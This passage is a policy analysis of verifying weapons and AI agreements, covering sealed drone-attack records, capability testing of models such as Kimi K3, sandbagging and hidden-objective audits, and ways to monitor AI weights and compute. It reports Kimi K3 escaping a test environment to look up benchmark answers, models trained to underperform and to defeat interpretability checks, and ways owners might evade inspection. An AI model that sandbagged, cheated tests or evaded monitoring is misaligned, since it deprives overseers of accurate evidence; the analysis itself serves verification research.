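Altmann's 2024 version adapts the scheme to drones that blow themselves up. Just before impact, they would send their data to the console, which would seal it. The organisation could choose attacks to examine at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a drone reacting faster than a person could or a swarm splitting into more groups than the available operators could control.

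These records would fit a rule requiring approval better than one requiring the ability to override, because an operator who lets an attack continue gives no command to record. To show that the operator could have stopped the attack, the console would also have to record whether the link was working, when the target appeared on the screen and how long the operator had to react. Records of regular practice aborts, sealed in the same way, could show that the weapons still responded to abort commands.

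### Secrecy, jamming and missing records

Armed forces would worry about giving away secrets. Altmann answers that the organisation would hold only hashes until the records had lost their military value, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. That delay works for a unit's position, which changes daily, but less well for camera quality or the way a force finds its targets, which may stay secret for decades.

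Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. The state would then have to seal each part of the record separately, because nobody can check a single hash against an incomplete file. They also say that a thief who stole the organisation's database would find only gibberish. This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show how many attacks a state had made and when. The organisation could reduce this risk by collecting the data less often, but this would give the state more time to tamper with it.

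Jamming is a harder problem. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, one attraction of autonomy is that a weapon can keep working after it loses its user's signal. A state that obeyed the treaty would have to bring its drones home or let them crash when enemy jamming was heaviest. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control but limits the drone's range. Sealed records can't remove a state's temptation to cheat when its drones are being jammed.

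Jamming can also leave gaps in the evidence. If the link fails between the command and the explosion, the weapon's data may never reach the console, even when the state is honest. A dishonest state can therefore blame jamming for gaps it created itself. Investigators could compare the gaps with other evidence of where and when jamming took place, but the two armies would often hold the best evidence.

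A state might also try to hand over only favourable records. The scheme deals with this fairly well, because the organisation chooses the records and already holds a hash of each. Suppose a state seals the records of 1,000 attacks, and 50 of those records would fail inspection. If the organisation picks 60 at random, it has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 50.

If the 50 attacks came from drones that the state never registered, the chance is zero, because those drones left no hashes. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue for finding such drones through routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, make, store and use remotely operated weapons. They also expect national intelligence to reveal any secret programme large enough to matter strategically. That may be true of a new class of missile, but it is less convincing for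 a software update to drones that a state already owns in large numbers.

The hash also can't show that the record was true to begin with, only that nobody changed it after sealing. A state could feed the console a staged video, or seat a soldier there to approve everything the software proposed. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software is running, might make it harder to use a staged video. The recording itself would help expose a soldier who approves everything, since an operator who approved forty targets in a minute was plainly not judging them. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to hold fire unless there is enough information to judge the target independently of the machine.

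Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat, and that the equipment needs development and testing. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. As it stands, the scheme would be most useful to an honest government that wanted to refute a false accusation. It would also expose carelessness, such as operators approving targets too quickly. It would offer much less protection against a government that planned its deception before the first attack.

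### Comparison with investigating a chemical attack

The chemical treaty also relies on investigation after the fact, but its investigators start with better evidence. Sarin in a bombed town proves a violation, because nobody has a lawful reason to use it there. The evidence is also found where the victims are. The OPCW could therefore reach conclusions about attacks in Syria, the hardest being who was responsible, even though the Syrian government kept the OPCW's attribution team out of the country.

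After a drone attack, investigators may know who launched it and that the drone was legal. They still need to establish whether a person approved the attack or could have stopped it, and the attacker holds most of the evidence. Wreckage can help a little if it contains an intact, unencrypted memory chip, which may hold code for an autonomous mode. That code would show that the drone could operate autonomously, but not necessarily that it did so during the attack.

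Sealed records are meant to fill this gap by creating evidence that a drone attack does not leave naturally. In Syria, data that chemists had kept from the 2014 disarmament work later helped investigators trace the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun. Hashes of the sealed records would likewise be reference data, collected before anyone knew which attack would need investigating. But a hash is useless unless the state later produces the record, whereas the chemists already had their data in full.

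A state could refuse to produce it. Refusing would break the treaty and look suspicious, but the investigators would still have no answer about the attack.

Random selection would give the scheme an advantage over the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which have never been used. If the organisation asked every member for a few dozen records each year, a request would not imply an accusation, and armed forces would get used to answering.

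Record checks could also be faster than the chemical investigations in Syria, but they would be too slow to meet Nitze's standard of timely detection. If the organisation waits a year before requesting records, a state could win a short war with autonomous weapons before it requested any.

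## Verifying that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer that promises its AI model cannot help someone break into a computer network or produce a pathogen has no direct way to prove it, because the promise is that a capability is missing. An army, by contrast, can at least show an inspector an override working. The developer can offer test results, training records or access to the model's internal workings, but these are only indirect evidence.

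### What a capability test can prove

Evaluators test for a dangerous capability by giving the model tasks that require it, along with the tools a real user might have, and counting how many it completes. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in this way. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model that is told about a software flaw can develop a complete attack on it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

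The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where an attack required a long series of steps. K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

A success like this proves that the model has the capability, provided the model did the work itself, which evaluators also have to check. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that K3 once escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

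Failure is much harder to interpret. In earlier tests of the two most capable models on the same simulated network, one completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven of ten. An evaluator who ran the weaker model only once would have had about a 40% chance of seeing it fail.

Repeating a test strengthens the evidence that a model lacks a capability, but only slowly. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. At a rate just under that, a user who made 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The estimate also applies only to the instructions and tools the evaluator used. Clearer instructions, a search engine or more computing time might raise the success rate considerably.

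A model may also perform worse in a test than in ordinary use, sometimes because its developer trained it to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a late 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the other models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. This ambiguity matters less to an inspector who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score counts either way.

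No reliable figure exists for how often evaluators underestimate models in real assessments. A missed capability, like a secret weapons programme, is counted only if somebody discovers it later.

An international inspectorate might also struggle to hire people who are good at these tests. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The paper also points out that a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A treaty could reduce the need for judgement by setting a maximum test score, as the CWC sets limits in tonnes, but its members would have to agree on what a score of 32% means for the safety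 of real networks.

### Refusing, not knowing and not relearning

A developer who promises that a model "cannot" help with an attack may mean that the model refuses, that it was never trained on the material, or that nobody could easily restore the knowledge. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

Refusal is the easiest to test, because an evaluator can make a range of harmful requests. Kimi K3 would have failed, since it helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But a model that refuses still has the knowledge. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, refusals can offer some protection against misuse by the public. They don't protect against the developer or a government that controls it, and those are the parties whose promises an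 arms control treaty has to check.

Refusals offer even less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with K3. Forkast notes that users can quickly remove the safeguards from such models. They can then run the models on computers without an internet connection. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

To verify that nobody taught a model dangerous material, an inspector would have to search its training data, which for a leading model can run to trillions of words, and establish that the developer's records were complete. Inspectors face the same problem when they check whether a state has declared all its weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful for checking many kinds of claims about AI. Both could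 help here, since an engineer who had loaded a forbidden collection of documents would know about it.

Even complete and accurate records would not prove that a model lacks the capability. The model can combine permitted facts to work out dangerous ones, much as a chemist can work out a synthesis without having read the recipe, and ordinary programming teaches many of the skills needed for hacking.

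To check whether someone could restore the knowledge cheaply, an inspector would have to try it on a copy of the model and record how much data, computing power and skilled labour it took. The significance of the cost would depend on who might attempt the retraining, since a defence ministry may easily afford what a criminal gang would find too expensive. The inspector's figure would also be only an upper limit on the minimum cost, because someone else might soon find a cheaper method.

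### Experiments on removing training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

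The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of 2,000 long books. Protections that developers add to a finished model have usually failed within a few dozen steps.

This is the best evidence that a developer can make a model's ignorance last, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than current models such as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. Collecting 2,000 books' worth of specialised text would be a serious obstacle for an amateur but hardly for a state, and a developer that has filtered its own data may already have the documents it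 removed.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found signs that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, which had fewer than 2 billion parameters, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000. It is an open question whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

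OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

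An inspector would want a test like this because it measures what a determined user could get a model to do, not only what it does as released. But the developer set the threshold, did the training and judged the result. It had an interest in releasing the model, although it also had more expertise than most outsiders.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided a rare comparison on a much larger model when it announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives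 rewards for good results.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general programming tasks. It measured the effect with an in-house test in which the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

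The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next without them, and they prevented only about a sixth of that increase. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming put to a different use.

The cuts also came late in training. According to the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data before training began.

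Suppose an inspector visited Moonshot to check its claims:

| Possible claim | What the inspector would need | What the inspector could certify |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the material lowered the score | Both versions of the model and the test | Yes, for that test, if the results held up |
| The released model refuses to help with attacks | The released model | Nothing yet: K3 did not refuse, and Moonshot's figures measure skill, not willingness |
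| Nobody taught it hacking material | Complete training records, including K3's | Probably not, because it inherited K3's training |
| Nobody could restore the missing skill cheaply | A serious attempt to restore it | Nothing yet: the published figures do not include such an attempt |
| It cannot carry out serious attacks | Any convincing success | No: a score of 81% points the other way |

Moonshot did not make the last of these claims. Its stated aim was to avoid advancing AI's hacking capabilities with an open model, and it ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit from open models, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

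A relative claim like this is easier to check than an absolute one, because the inspector can run the same test on every model. But it is less reassuring, because the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

Moonshot published the weights in early November, so outsiders can test the released model, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the version that Moonshot kept. A certificate for the released model would also be of limited use, because it would not cover the more capable version that the company had already built.

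An assessment can also go out of date within months. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. An inspector who certified in July that K3 was weak at hacking would have been right, but K3.1 Pro, the same underlying model with more training, solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's test.

### What outsiders saw at Anthropic

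The developer holds the training records, unreleased versions and internal test results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had unusually close access to such evidence in 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was assessing AI's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy treats this ability as a source of risk because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than people can supervise it.

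Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the project between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment, while keeping the right to require redactions.

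METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could believe that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

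METR saw more evidence than it could publish. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow further progress.

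The access still made a difference. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

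In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

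Anthropic's arrangement with METR resembles managed access under the CWC, except that managed access protects only secrets irrelevant to compliance. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and the information it removed was often the most relevant evidence. Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily, whereas CWC members have to accept inspections.

For the public, METR's judgement is much better than the company's word alone. A rival government would probably want its own experts to see the evidence, and Anthropic would have even more reason to keep it from them. The records that would show how dangerous a model is could also show how to build one, which is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe.

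To get around this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trusted could examine the secret material and report only its conclusion. The OPCW's restricted software similarly reports only whether a sample contains a listed chemical. An AI inspector would require better technology, and both sides would have to be sure nobody had tampered with it.

### The dispute over perplexity

A single number that every developer could report would reveal much less than internal records. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It would be measured after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the model learns from a huge collection of documents.

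For each token in a text the model has not seen before, it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

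OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Under a proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

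The proposal has an advantage over the limits on computing power that many earlier plans relied on. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed limit gets weaker every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

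Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could easily worsen their loss without weakening the finished model. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning,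 which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Moonshot's models illustrate the first drawback. K3.1 Pro began as K3, so a limit based on pretraining loss would have treated the two the same or nearly so, although the score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%. Loss is also an average over a whole text, so a model could know a lot about one dangerous subject without noticeably changing the average.

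Kaplan's warning about gaming the measure holds because capability tests show the presence of an ability more reliably than its absence. A model cannot predict unseen text well by luck, so a low loss is good evidence of ability, but a high loss may only mean that somebody made the model look worse than it is. Companies normally want high scores on AI tests, but a limit would give them a reason to want poor ones.

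It also matters who does the measuring, because each company uses its own code, and OpenAI's 0.76 would not be comparable to a 0.76 from Anthropic. Inspectors could bring their own secret text, as OPCW teams bring their own instruments, but would have to replace it once a developer had seen it. The Rupture Brief notes that the OpenAI proposals name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators based inside the companies.

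Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what negotiators would want a treaty to limit, but they are harder to measure. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the research speedup gives an idea of how imprecise that measurement still is. Pachocki's measure is precise but leaves out much of what matters, so it would work better as a trigger for further testing by the developer than as proof that a model is safe.

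### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works by examining its internal calculations. If their methods were reliable enough, an inspector could look for dangerous knowledge directly instead of trying to draw it out with questions.

Anthropic tested part of this idea in 2025 with an exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it. The exercise is better evidence about detection than the practice visits to biological sites in the 1990s, because none of those visits included a planted violation.

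The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success does not show that interpretability was decisive. They were also looking for a goal rather than a missing capability. In the British exercise with underperforming models, methods that examined the models' internal workings looked promising at first, but the team preparing the models found ways to defeat these methods, which also sometimes raised false alarms about honest models.

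Fujimoto and Benz concluded in 2026 that interpretability was not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. They contrasted it with physical measurements, such as the neutron readings from Soviet missiles, which trained experts could check against objective standards. Chemical inspectors carry a library of known patterns from one company to the next, but AI inspectors could not simply do the same, because two models may store the same fact in different places and forms.

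Better methods would help most in proving that a model has a capability. An inspector who found a part of the model that represented the steps for making a pathogen, and showed that the model used it, would have strong evidence even if the model had shown no sign of the capability in any test. If the inspector found nothing, they would need to know how often the method misses knowledge the model has. Researchers could estimate this by planting knowledge in some models and asking inspectors to find it, but the estimate would be less reliable for a model whose developer had trained it to evade the method.

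## Keeping track of AI software between inspections

Even a perfect test of an AI model applies only to the version the inspectors saw. How much this matters depends on how long a violation stays visible, and a simple calculation shows the difference between a factory and software.

### How long a violation stays visible

In an example with invented figures, a state makes a forbidden chemical at a declared plant for 60 days and then needs 35 days to clean up. Inspectors come at random, once a year on average, and give five days' notice.

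If notice arrives during production, the state starts cleaning at once but still has 30 days of work left when the inspectors come. If notice arrives during the clean-up, the state escapes only if it can finish within five days. Inspectors therefore catch the state if they arrive between day 5 and day 95, so the exposed window is 60 + 35 − 5 = 90 days. If visits occur at random at a constant average rate, the chance that at least one falls in the window is:

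1 − e^(−90/365) ≈ 22%

Now suppose a developer runs a forbidden AI model for 60 days and can replace it with the approved one in an hour. With five days' notice of each inspection, the developer always has time to switch, so the inspectors find the approved model every time, even if they come every week. The formula for the window doesn't apply here, because it holds only when cleaning up takes longer than the notice period.

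| Case | Visits a year | Exposed window | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 1 | 90 days | 22% |
| Chemical plant | 4 | 90 days | 63% |
| Software that the owner can restore within the notice period | Any number | None | 0% |
| The same software, with a reliable log kept for a year | 1 | 425 days | 69% |

Surprise visits would help less than one might expect, because a guard could defeat one by delaying the inspectors at the gate for only an hour.

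The calculation assumes that the state cannot predict the visits, that the site is declared, and that inspectors recognise any violation under way when they arrive, which is optimistic for AI. It also assumes that cleaning up removes all the evidence. This was not true in Iraq, where purchase records for growth medium remained after the bacteria were gone.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a lasting trace. If the data centre kept a log that the owner could not alter or switch off, and each entry lasted a year, the evidence would be available for 60 + 365 = 425 days. With a permanent log, the next inspection would find the violation no matter when it took place. But with one random visit a year, the average wait would be a year, which may be too late to meet Nitze's standard of timely detection.

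### Fingerprints of the weights

The simplest way to tell whether a model has changed is to compare cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of its weights, like those Altmann proposed for records of drone attacks. Inspectors compute a hash when they test the model. Later they compute another from the file the owner is using and check that the two match.

Model fingerprinting is ready to use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that computes a model's fingerprint once, when the model starts, and links it to the record of every later use. Fingerprinting a very large model can be slow on an ordinary processor, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes doing it on GPUs, the chips that run the model.

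A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the weights, although a series of them would show how often the owner updates the model. A match proves that the file is the one the inspectors tested, but not that the owner uses it. The owner could keep the approved weights on a disk to show inspectors and run different weights.

A fingerprint also covers only the data that was hashed. A drone's override depends on the program around its AI model, so inspectors would need fingerprints of the whole program and its settings. Updates are also a problem, because a harmless update changes the fingerprint as completely as a dangerous one. If a developer releases a new version every month, inspectors have to test each one or trust the developer's account of what changed.

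### Attestation of what a machine is running

Attestation is meant to connect the approved file to the machine that is using it. It works roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading.
2. The inspector sends a random number. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the number together, so the owner cannot send an old report again.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

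Scher and Thiergart see this as a way to confirm that the model in use is the one inspectors tested. It could also protect the developer, because the same hardware features encrypt the weights while the model runs. The inspector would learn which version a machine had loaded and when.

These protections now slow AI systems only modestly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of models on eight recent Nvidia chips with the protections on and off. The protections slowed a well-configured system by about 1 to 3% when it was answering requests and by 10 to 13% when it was training. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the protections were secure.

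The weak point of these systems is physical security. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have given up resistance to physical attack to keep the systems fast, so a customer also has to judge whether the building is secure. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a way to attest to properties of large models, does not try to defend against someone who swaps the GPUs or taps the memory. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but an arms inspector has to worry about the owner of the building, who has unlimited physical access and may have a government's help.

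*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt current chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. A rival government would also have to trust the manufacturer's signature, and China might not trust an American manufacturer's.

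Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a treaty needs chips that show when someone has tampered with them, as IAEA seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. This is a more realistic aim, and it would let inspectors detect some of the tampering that happens between inspections, because a broken seal stays broken until the next one.

### Recomputing logged work

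Inspectors who do not trust the owner's chips could repeat some of the work on their own chips. The owner would log each request, the model's answer and the settings used. The inspectors would pick entries at random, run the same requests through the declared model and compare the answers with those in the log.

The answers may not match exactly even if the owner is honest, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change a word. *DiFR* (2025) therefore scores how well each token of the logged answer fits the declared model and settings. A poor score over many tokens suggests that the owner used different weights or a less precise version of the model that is cheaper to run.

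Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate how many random checks it takes to find a false record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Such checks would quickly expose a developer that had secretly replaced its model. But if only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%, so the same checks would probably miss the few conversations that someone may need to get help with a pathogen.

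Recomputation exposes more than a fingerprint does, because the checking computer needs the weights and the users' requests. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate "trusted cluster" for this. The inspectors would supply and guard its chips, and the host would control everything that left the building. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open problem.

Cryptographic proofs might let inspectors check a model's calculations without being given its weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner seals the weights and the intermediate results of a calculation. The inspector then follows a random path from the answer back to the input and checks the arithmetic at each step. *Sable* (2026) offers a stricter proof that a model produced an answer exactly as stated. It currently suits only models with public weights,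 because the proofs expose some of the weights. Secret models would matter more for a treaty, and the method needs more work before it suits them.

### Sealed logs at the edge of a data centre

Random checks can select only from work the owner has logged. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to seal a record of everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, much as Gubrud and Altmann would seal records of drone attacks. Devices on every cable into the building would send hashes of the traffic to the inspectors, who could later ask for the data behind some of the hashes. The owner would send the data to a secure facility, where computers would check whether they match the hashes and whether the declared model could have produced the data.

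An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. A second splitter lets the inspectors check the owner's equipment. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, so this arrangement avoids the worst problem with attestation.

The arrangement resembles one at Votkinsk in Russia, described by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory there and watched every truck that left. They did not need to see the whole production line, because any banned missile would have had to leave through the gate. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly monitor the cables that carry data in and out, without needing to see everything inside.

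But someone could also carry a model out on a disk, so the design depends on strict physical security, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. The design is meant to keep a forbidden model's results from leaving the building, but it does not stop the owner from running the model inside. The owner might still hide some information in ordinary-looking answers, and Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining gap.

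As with the drone records, the number of hashes might show how busy the data centre is. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

None of these methods can find a copy on a machine that the inspectors do not know about. A fingerprint can identify a copy only after someone has found it. Inspectors have to ask a machine for an attestation, they need a log for recomputation, and they can tap a cable only if they know about the building. A developer could open its whole data centre to inspectors while keeping a second copy of the weights somewhere else.

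### Chips as the counterpart of chemical precursors

The CWC controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves, because an army needs tonnes of these ingredients, and that much is hard to hide. Many researchers want to monitor AI chips for a similar reason. A copied model takes up almost no space, but training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power and cooling.

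*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat chips the way nuclear agreements treat uranium and plutonium. Critics object that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons technology. Chemical precursors are a closer match in this respect, since many also have ordinary industrial uses.

A chemical plant uses up its ingredients, so inspectors can check whether the amounts bought, used and left over agree. This method doesn't work for AI chips, because the same chip can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next. Inspectors would therefore have to account for how each chip was used over time.

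Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did and inspectors would verify as much of it as they could. The operator would then have to show that the unverified hours were too few for a violation to have occurred.

A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. Over 30 days, the chips run for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95% of those chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations.

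*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for any above 10^22. In this example, the unverified 5% would reach half the ban threshold in a month, which is 50 times the approval threshold.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to verify:

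- the owner has accurately declared how it used its chips
- those uses comply with the rules
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work
- there are no hidden data centres.

They propose six ways of checking, which they call layers. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate equipment, with one tapping the cables between chips and the other using sensors to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer could verify all four claims on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six.

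The human layers could start soonest. OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google's for Gemini has 1,254, so a large project gives inspectors many people to talk to. A secret project would involve fewer, carefully chosen people, and their number would shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

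Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and similarly concluded that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, for example, might take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Existing laws don't depend on such tools. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on developers to report the figure.

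*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement that might use this kind of monitoring. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. A joint technical body would compare tamper-evident records from data centres with lists of chips, and would ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The agreement would only prevent surprises, without limiting what either country built.

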